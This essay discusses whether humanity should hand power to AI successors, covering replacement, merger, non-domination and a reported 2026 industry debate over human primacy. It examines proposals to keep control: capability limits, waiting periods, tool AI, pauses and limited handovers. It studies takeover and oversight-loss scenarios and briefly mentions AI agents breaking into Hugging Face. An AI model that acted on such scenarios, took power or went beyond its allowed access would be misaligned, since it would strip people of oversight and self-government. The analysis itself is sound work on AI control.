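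People could lose much of their power by treating AI systems fairly. If a trillion AI minds each had a vote, they would outnumber human voters by more than a hundred to one. Refusing them the vote would be hard to justify if they were our equals, but giving it to them would let whoever made the most copies win elections. Some philosophers also think that human beings matter more than animals because human minds are more sophisticated. By the same reasoning, AI systems with still more sophisticated minds might matter more than we do. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong find it suspiciously self-serving to set the highest level of moral status exactly at the human level.

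### Force, decline and merger

Replacement by force would violate the rights of people now alive, however happy the survivors were. Alexander imagined a fleet of aliens, more advanced than us and presumably as conscious, coming to kill everyone and take the Earth. He bet that even Page would want humanity to defend itself, and he didn't think that would be speciesist, just as it wouldn't have been racist for Native Americans to resist English colonists. The argument for replacement also depends on the successors being morally superior to us, which is less likely if they kill weaker people for their land.

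Someone who believes strictly in maximising total happiness could defend the killing if it led to enough future happiness, but the same principle would let happier human beings kill less happy ones whenever the gain was large enough, which hardly anyone accepts. A vote couldn't make the killing acceptable either, because a majority can't consent to death on behalf of everyone else.

Voluntary decline would kill nobody. If women had one child each on average, every generation would be about half the size of the one before, and the world's eight billion people would have fewer than a thousand descendants after 23 generations, or roughly 700 years. South Korea's birth rate is already below one child per woman. People who are never conceived have no rights to violate, so the objection to force doesn't apply.

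For the decline to be voluntary, however, people must have had a real alternative. A couple who can't afford children because machines have made their work worthless haven't freely chosen to let AI replace them. The same may be true of people whose AI companions were designed to be more attractive than any human partner. Even if every couple chose freely, the decline would result from their combined choices, and nobody would have chosen it.

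Voluntary decline would also be unlikely to end in extinction. Some people would keep having large families, and their children would make up more and more of the population. For Shiller's plan to end in extinction, somebody would have to stop them, probably by coercion, and he does not think that anyone should.

He also requires that replacement do comparatively little harm to the living. He thinks the last human beings needn't be lonely, because they would have one another and their artificial offspring. John Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, lends this some support by arguing that such offspring could make our lives more meaningful, partly because human-like lives would go on after we die. But biological descendants would also carry on human-like lives, so his argument supports creating artificial minds but not human extinction. Replacement would still do great harm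 to people who badly want grandchildren.

In a gradual merger, people would add machinery to their brains until little of the original was left. Musk described the goal of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, as a symbiosis of humans and AI, according to Roytburg. Sutton counts augmented humans among our possible successors. If each step is voluntary and the person's memories, concerns and relationships continue throughout, it seems wrong to call this replacement, since it is more like growing up. If instead the process leaves only a machine that mistakenly believes it is that person, the person has died without anyone noticing.

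Alexander doubts that a merger will happen by default. Surgeons could implant a gun in a soldier's arm, but the gun is more useful in his hand. A true merger with AI would mean rewiring the whole brain, which is much harder than connecting it to a computer. For about ten years after Deep Blue's victory, a grandmaster working with a chess program could beat the program playing alone, but now the human partner adds nothing. By the time engineers can merge people with AI, the human part may also add nothing. A few people might still merge for their own sake, but competition would give nobody else a reason to.

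Consent deals only with the rights of the people replaced. If everyone freely chose unconscious machines as their successors, nobody's rights would be violated, but no one would be left to enjoy the future. A takeover by kind and joyful minds might lead to a better future and still seriously violate the rights of the people they replaced.

### When people survive and the future still disappoints

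The argument for replacement is right that human survival doesn't guarantee a good future. People could survive, keep control of AI and still waste most of what was possible. William MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays partly written with Fin Moorhouse, argues that this may be a larger problem than extinction. He writes *S* for the chance that humanity avoids a near-total loss of value this century, for instance through extinction or a takeover by misaligned AI, and *F* for how good the future is on average if it does. *F* is a fraction of the best future that humanity could feasibly achieve, so the future's expected value is

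$$V=S\times F$$

MacAskill puts *S* above 80 per cent and *F* below 10 per cent. If *S* were exactly 80 per cent and *F* exactly 10 per cent, *V* would be 8 per cent. Removing every threat to survival would raise *V* to 10 per cent, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making every surviving future as good as possible would raise it to 80 per cent, a gain of 72 points, which is 36 times as large. Raising *F* from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing every threat to survival.

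These results depend on *F* being low. MacAskill and Moorhouse think it could be low even in a world without poverty, war or disease, because such a world could be wonderful compared with today and still fall far short of the best. Like many slave-owning societies, its citizens might be making a terrible moral mistake without noticing, perhaps by mistreating conscious machines.

They also suggest that a future's value may be the product of several factors. Suppose there are six, such as freedom, happiness and the treatment of other minds, and a civilisation gets each of them 70 per cent right. The product is 0.7⁶, or about 12 per cent, whereas the average is 70 per cent. Much of the disagreement about *F* is therefore about whether one serious failure can ruin an otherwise good future, as Yudkowsky thought.

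Even if the best futures are a small target, people might reach them. They might come to agree on what is good, or those who know what is good might trade with everyone else. For example, people who cared only about Earth could leave distant galaxies to people who wanted to fill them with happy minds. MacAskill and Moorhouse doubt that this will happen by default.

The main reply to MacAskill is that nobody knows how to raise *F*. He considers this the strongest argument against his view, and claims only that improving the future is about as important as securing survival. Suppose a billion dollars could remove a tenth of the threat to survival, which would be worth 0.2 points on his figures. To do as much good by improving the future, the same money would have to close only one 360th of the gap between the average surviving future and the best one. But nobody can check whether a reform passed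 today will make the galaxy better in a million years, whereas a laboratory can test whether a vaccine works. People alive now also have a special claim on our help, and nearly all of them want to go on living.

In his figures, MacAskill treats a takeover by misaligned AI as worth almost nothing, which supporters of replacement would dispute. If the futures that people lose were instead worth half as much as the average surviving one, removing every threat to survival would gain only 1 point. But he and Moorhouse allow that a society run by AI systems could come close to the best possible future if those systems found the right moral view and cared about acting on it.

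For now, MacAskill recommends aiming for "viatopia", a state of society from which people can reach a very good future without knowing in advance what it looks like. The danger of extinction would be very low, people with many different moral views could flourish, and people would think carefully before making major decisions. They could study machine consciousness for centuries before deciding how much of the universe to share with AI, a decision they could not reconsider if they had already made way for successors.

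## Whether people can still matter once AI makes the decisions

MacAskill's viatopia leaves people in charge of the decisions that matter most. In other hopeful accounts of the future, machines do the work and make most decisions, while people live long, pleasant lives but have little say in how the world runs.

### Living well without being needed

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom asks what people would do all day if society were well governed and technology were about as good as physics allows. He thinks they would have a bigger problem than losing their jobs, because machines would also remove the reason for much of what they do in their free time. Someone who exercises to stay healthy could take a pill instead, and someone who enjoys choosing furniture would get a better result by letting an AI choose it. A robot might even comfort a baby better than its parents do.

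Bostrom argues that a good deal of what people value would remain. Pleasure and beauty don't depend on being needed, and people can set themselves artificial goals, as they do in games. Some purposes also require a particular human being. If a woman wants her father to sing at her wedding, a machine with a better voice is no substitute. People could therefore remain useful to one another even after the economy no longer required their labor.

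Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, took a similar view of meaning in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024). He pointed out that people already enjoy many things they aren't the best at, and he thought meaning comes mostly from relationships. Most of the essay is about what AI could do for health and prosperity, including 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within five to ten years. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he described the earlier essay as the dream of a civilisation that had already dealt with the risks.

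He was much less sure how people would get an income. Possibly, he said, AI systems would run an economy and give people resources for whatever the systems judged worth rewarding, with that judgement ultimately derived from human values. He offered this as speculation and expected every such scheme to have problems. People in that economy might be very rich, but an AI would decide how much they received.

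The survey *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* finds that most hopeful accounts of this kind skip the dangerous transition, when AI is automating its own development and nobody has settled who will hold power. Some proposals rely on abundance to make people cooperate, on the grounds that fighting over a larger share is pointless when everyone's share is growing enormously. The survey raises the question of what would prevent a last scramble for position before the abundance arrives.

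Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who used to work at OpenAI, has compared people's relationship to a much more capable AI with a child's relationship to a parent. Parents have almost total power over small children, and most children do well. This is partly because their parents are kind, but also because neighbours and courts can step in, and because the parents' power shrinks every year until the child is an adult. Training might give an AI something like a parent's affection, but no court could remove people from the care of a superintelligence that neglected them. People also wouldn't outgrow its care unless their own abilities increased.

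### Dependence on a kind master

The republican tradition in political philosophy, named after the Roman republic, holds that people in this position would be unfree even if the AI never harmed them. Philip Pettit, its best-known supporter today, defines freedom as non-domination. In his account, one person dominates another by having the power to interfere in the other's choices at will, even without using it.

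The usual example is a slave with a kind master who never gives an order or raises a hand. If freedom meant only that nobody interferes, this slave would be free. Republicans say he isn't, because he does everything by his master's permission. He has to stay on good terms with the master and watch what he says, and the master could die and leave him to a cruel nephew.

Robert Sparrow applied this idea to AI in 2023 and argued that a friendly superintelligence would still be our master. Morgan Luck (2025) replied in *Freedom, AI and God* that domination by a friendly AI might not be so bad. The comparison with God strongly supports this reply. Many believers think an all-powerful God could interfere in anything they do, so they seem to be dominated under Pettit's definition. Yet few of them think this makes their lives worse, because they also believe God is perfectly good.

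If an AI's kindness could never fail, nobody would need to flatter it or worry about a cruel successor. The only republican objection left would be that people live by its permission, and it is hard to show that someone who doesn't mind this is mistaken. But nobody knows how to establish that an AI's kindness will never fail. And while believers don't decide whether God exists, people can decide whether to build an AI that rules them. Someone can accept an all-powerful ruler as part of the universe and still think it wrong to build one, especially for neighbours who object to living under it.

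Republicans accept some kinds of dependence, but they demand that the people subject to a power control it. A patient under anaesthetic is completely in the surgeon's power for a few hours, but the patient chose the surgeon, can sue afterwards and will wake up. By that standard, an AI could make many decisions without being a master, as long as people could find out what it was doing, overrule it and replace it.

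Another way to limit a master's power is to let people leave. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* describes a family of proposals in which different groups each build the society they want and nobody can force a person to stay in one. The right to leave protects people only if they have somewhere to go and something stops the powerful from keeping them in. Whatever enforces that right must be stronger than any of the societies, and nobody can leave its jurisdiction. In a liberal country the state enforces it, and voters have some control over the state. If a superintelligence enforced it, people could choose among many societies but would be under the superintelligence's power in all of them.

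### The silent consensus

On 22 October 2026 Dean Ball, head of strategic futures at OpenAI and a former White House adviser on AI, told an audience at Harvard that the AI industry had quietly accepted the end of human primacy, by which he means humanity's position as the main actor on Earth. He published the lecture as an essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, and on an OpenAI blog under the title *The Silent Consensus* (2026), with a note that the views were his own.

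Ball describes a gradual disempowerment that ends with people as passengers in a very nice car that AI is driving. He also says that the people building AI don't all think this outcome is good, but they think it is inevitable, or at least can't describe an alternative that would survive superintelligence.

The consensus is hard to document because people rarely state it, and Ball says he mostly infers it from what they imply. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes an employee of a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule everyone. He didn't prefer this outcome, but he feared it less than everybody dying. Teslo doesn't name him, and she had lived in San Francisco for only three weeks. Mowshowitz quotes an OpenAI employee, who writes as "roon", as saying that it is easy to oppose a handover in principle, but that organisations keep drifting towards bringing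 it about faster. But Mowshowitz also reports that Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, disavows the consensus, and that Boaz Barak of OpenAI wants people to keep control. Some people in the industry clearly hold the view, but nobody has shown how common it is.

Ball defends human primacy on the basis of history and individual rights. Human beings built civilisation, he argues, and it belongs to them. He adds that a citizen doesn't lose standing because a neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a cleverer machine should change that. He avoids the argument that AI is a mere tool that lacks real understanding, which he thinks will look worse every year as AI solves problems that defeated people for decades or centuries.

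His point about rights is a good answer to anyone who thinks people should give up power simply because AI would use it better. Nobody proposes taking away a foolish man's vote and giving it to his wise neighbour, who already has her own. But if some AI systems turned out to be persons, the same principle would seem to entitle them to a vote too, so it doesn't put human beings above everyone else.

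The argument from history does single out human beings, but it is weaker. Nobody alive today built civilisation, and an immigrant who becomes a citizen has as much say in her new country as the descendants of its founders, although her ancestors played no part in its history. Ball also grants that AI systems are in some sense heirs to civilisation, since they have learned from nearly everything people have written. History may explain why people care so much about running their own civilisation, but it doesn't show that they have an exclusive right to run it.

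The Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the “Human Chauvinism” Trap of AI* agrees that people should keep their primacy but complains that Ball gives no account of virtue, or of what people should do with that primacy. It also objects to his remedies. According to the student magazine, he suggested in the lecture that companies should stop building the most dangerous kinds of system, that only a trusted few should have certain information about AI, and that the government might nationalise the industry. If this is accurate, Ball's plan could keep humanity in charge while leaving most people with very little influence. It would meet Bales's standard, by which even a human dictator does not disenfranchise humanity, but it would fail the republican standard.

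### Who said what in November

Other executives joined in during November. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in a post quoted at length by TheWrap that nobody should be content with a "handover" of society to AI. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control of unlimited recursive self-improvement, or of a superintelligence a thousand times more capable than they are. He considered it lazy to call superintelligence inevitable and ask only how to make it safe. He thought a future where everyone has more agency would require the whole industry to leave its default path.

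The only concrete change TheWrap reports is Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg's proposal that AI companies use the vast majority of their computing power to serve customers rather than to speed up AI research. This would slow AI's self-improvement. But customers include companies that want to replace staff and governments that want to automate offices, so the proposal could hasten the loss of influence that Ball describes.

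On 25 November the news site Axios reported that rival executives were pushing back against a view common inside Anthropic. According to a summary of the report in Yeni Şafak, a Turkish newspaper, some employees associated with Amodei had come to agree that people will and should hand authority to AI safely, and should not fight to keep it. The claim that insiders approve of this outcome is much stronger than Ball's, and it rests entirely on unnamed sources. Altman and Wang have said publicly what they oppose, but their remarks aren't evidence of what anyone at Anthropic believes. Ball told Axios on the record that the view was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, and that only some of them think it good.

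Anthropic disputed the report, and Amodei answered it the same day in a post that NDTV Profit reprints. He called it absurd to claim that he wanted to surrender human free will to AI. He wrote that defenders of autocracy have argued since ancient Greece that it makes better and faster decisions than democracy. He argued that even if they were right, people shouldn't give up self-government for efficiency, and he thinks the same argument applies to government by AI.

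Amodei's published writing mostly supports him. Mowshowitz looked for contrary evidence, and the closest he found was a slide from a 2023 Anthropic presentation, which he doubted had gone through full corporate approval. The passage in *Machines of Loving Grace* about AI systems distributing income is also awkward for Amodei, although he offered it as one speculation among several. His employees' views could still differ from his.

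Both sides also have commercial reasons to talk this way. Anthropic and OpenAI compete for customers, staff and the goodwill of politicians, and it helps to be seen as the company on humanity's side. Amodei accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products as Anthropic.

### Automating a task and surrendering a government

Amodei's defence depends on distinguishing governing from doing tasks. He opposes letting AI govern, but has mixed views on letting it drive cars, design drugs or write software. He thinks such automation could save many lives, but that it could also destroy jobs too quickly, and that people sometimes prefer to do things themselves. He singles out AI research as a task where too much automation could make AI improve faster than anyone can control.

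The distinction is clear when a parliament votes to hand its powers to a machine. It is less clear when officials automate one task after another, because governing consists largely of tasks. Suppose a ministry makes 1,000 decisions a day, an AI drafts them all, and the minister has time to examine ten. She keeps full legal authority, but she sees only 1 per cent of what she signs. If 20 of the drafts are badly wrong and she picks ten at random, the chance that she finds at least one of the 20 is

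$$1-0.98^{10}\approx 0.18$$

She will find nothing wrong on four days out of five. She would do better to examine the ten most important decisions, but she would probably have to ask the AI which those are.

No one in this ministry has surrendered government to AI, and each step is the kind of automation that Amodei says he has mixed views about. The number of tasks that people delegate is therefore weak evidence of whether they still govern. Better tests are whether the minister could reject the AI's advice without the ministry breaking down, whether she has a second source of advice, and whether enough of her staff could still do the work. Amodei applies a similar standard to AI research when he says that Claude should not build its successors without meaningful human supervision or understanding. He could extend it to ministries, but it would make automation slower and more expensive,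 and delay and expense push people to stop supervising.

### The announcements of 30 November

Five days later both companies announced steps meant to keep people in control. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a limit on how intelligent superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limit could rise as safety methods improve and human abilities grow. To pass each threshold, a company would have to show it had adequate safeguards. At the first threshold, the main question would be whether people can still monitor what the system does.

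Altman and Brockman argue that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI system if it were vastly beyond their understanding. This fits the republican view, since people can't control a power whose decisions they can't judge.

To measure capability, OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If *pᵢ* is the probability that the model gave to the *i*th word before seeing it, then over a text of *N* words

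$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

A model that always gives the correct word a one-in-eight chance has a perplexity of 8, and one that always gives it a one-in-four chance has a perplexity of 4. A lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls the measure its closest approximation of a model's IQ and has promised to publish its own figures.

Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next word, is a seriously flawed way to judge how far AI exceeds people. Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found in 2022 that even fairly small language models were better than people at this task. Models passed the human level long before anybody thought they were cleverer than people, so perplexity can rank models against each other but can't show how far any of them exceeds us. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports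 that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has admitted that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't check OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

The proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it. OpenAI wants AI companies to agree on shared standards, while Amodei wants laws. His *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls for compulsory risk assessments and audits, outside evaluators with almost the same access as employees, and official power to hold back models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities.

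Anthropic also acted on its own, postponing the main training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Business Standard reports that Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay. Smaller research projects are continuing, and Anthropic will delay the training further if its safety work isn't ready in January, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

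The company will also try out a 14-day waiting period after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, during which it won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. It can still use the model for safety and security work once it has judged that doing so is safe. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which a regulator could extend. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* points out that he presents his company's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

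A waiting period has little effect while progress is slow, but a large effect if AI starts building its successors quickly. The table shows how many new models a company could produce each year if it had to finish each model and then wait before starting work on the next.

| Days to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 30 | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
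| 10 | 36.5 | 15.2 | 3.7 |

A 90-day wait would limit new models to about four a year, however quickly they could be built, while a 14-day wait would allow as many as 26. The real effect would be smaller, because a company could continue its work with human researchers and older models during the wait. A single new model could also be a very large step.

Two weeks is also a short time to understand a new model. METR's evaluators spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, about as long as the wait that Amodei proposes for the law, and still had little confidence in their forecast for the following year.

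In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz welcomes several of Amodei's ideas but doubts they will have much force. He suspects a company could easily write a risk report that satisfies a regulator but reveals little. He says Anthropic already keeps one safety framework for California's law and another for its own use. He also thinks the companies have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised.

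### Whether control and superintelligence can coexist

Mowshowitz makes the more basic objection that every plan he knows of for building superintelligence would let AI take charge, lead to something worse, or be too unstable to last. He thinks most company leaders don't want to hand control to AI but have no better plan and hope a solution will turn up along the way. The only option he knows of that is better than handing control to AI is not to build superintelligence.

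Barak's plan is one of those he has in mind. Barak wants aligned AI systems, under human supervision, to stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep those too weak to endanger the world. Barak himself says the current path leads to a quick loss of control, and his plan needs a cap on the pace of progress. He has no good way to set or implement that cap.

OpenAI's limit has the same weakness. A company with a system just below the limit could gain an advantage by going slightly above it, and so could a company that stopped waiting for human approval. OpenAI acknowledges that its pause in September was costly and that it doesn't know whether its rivals follow similar standards. Suppose that five companies each have a 95 per cent chance of keeping to the limit in any given year, independently of one another. The chance that all five keep to it for ten years is

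$$0.95^{5\times10}\approx 0.08$$

If inspections and penalties raised each company's yearly chance to 99.9 per cent, the chance for the whole decade would be 95 per cent. Mowshowitz is therefore right about voluntary limits, but his argument is much weaker against limits that governments enforce well. The argument is also incomplete, because he mostly reports that he has found no stable plan, and somebody may still find one.

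An agreement not to build superintelligence would also depend on every company and country keeping to it, but it would have some advantages. Inspectors can see a huge data centre more easily than they can tell whether a minister understands the advice she signs. A company that broke the ban would also have to start from much less capable systems, which would give others time to respond. Under a limit like OpenAI's, the company would already have a system close to the forbidden one.

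### Tools that advise but don't act

One way to leave the default path is to build AI that answers questions but doesn't act. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed this in 2012 under the name "tool AI". His example was Google Maps, which finds a route but leaves the driving to a person. The driver chooses the destination and can ignore the directions, so is not a passenger in Ball's sense. The proposal doesn't depend on the claim that AI lacks real understanding, because a tool of this kind can be very intelligent.

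The main objection to limiting AI to advice is economic. The writer Gwern Branwen argued in 2016 that systems that act will beat systems that only advise, because waiting for a person to approve every step slows them down. AI companies have since moved toward systems that act, and that shift produced the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Keeping AI to advice would therefore require rules that bind competitors.

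People can also depend too heavily on advice. A driver who has followed a navigation tool's directions for years may not be able to find the way without them. If the tool also suggests where to go, and the driver always agrees, the driver is not much different from a passenger.

### Not building superintelligence

Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gives up human control, while Mowshowitz would stop work toward it now. Their statement commits OpenAI to very little until someone decides how to tell when building it would give up that control.

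Amodei considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable. He thinks that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are too great to give up, and that companies can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei's concern about authoritarian states is a good reason for one country not to stop alone, but it doesn't justify rejecting a pause that includes everybody. Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say plainly whether he would support such a pause. Rendall and colleagues argue that China doesn't yet seem determined to race for superintelligence, and that an American push to build it first could provoke the race it is meant to win. They warn that a race could also make war more likely, because if either side thought the other was about to gain a decisive advantage, it might strike first in a crisis or hand decisions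 about nuclear weapons to machines. But a government's intentions can change faster than a rival can catch up, so a joint pause would have to rely on inspections rather than trust.

The lost benefits are a stronger objection to a pause. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later, and a long pause would mean many more such deaths. The number depends on how much medicine can gain from systems below superintelligence, which this kind of pause would allow. Amodei's remaining reason is that superintelligence can be built safely, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation of this claim or of how Anthropic would find out in time if it were wrong.

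### A limited handover

People could hand over some authority to AI and set limits on it. Democracies already do this with human experts. In 1997 the British government let the Bank of England set interest rates, and Parliament can take that power back by passing a law. A country could similarly let an AI run its electricity grid or tax system for a fixed term, while keeping enough trained people to take over.

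In an emergency, the Roman republic gave one man, the dictator, nearly unlimited power for up to six months. For about three hundred years, the dictators gave that power back. In 82 BC the general Sulla became dictator with no time limit, after taking Rome with an army loyal to him. He later resigned, but Julius Caesar, who also had an army, became dictator for life in 44 BC. The time limit had worked while the republic had forces that the dictator did not control.

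The main objection to handing power to AI for a limited term is that people may be unable to take it back. By the date set for its return, machines may run the police, the army and the grid, and few people may remember how to run them. People have to maintain their ability to take over throughout the term, for instance by having human staff run the grid for several weeks each year. Such exercises cost money and produce worse results while they last, so every government will be tempted to cancel them.

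The largest version of this idea is a settlement with AI successors, in which people accept a fixed share of the universe and govern themselves within it. According to *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, the AI would have to offer or accept the deal, the share would have to be large enough for people to flourish, and something would have to keep the AI to its word. Most people would hardly notice that the rest of the universe was closed to them, but if the AI later wanted Earth as well, they might have nothing to bargain with. Any such settlement is therefore safer if people make it while the AI still needs something from them and keep defences that the AI doesn't run.
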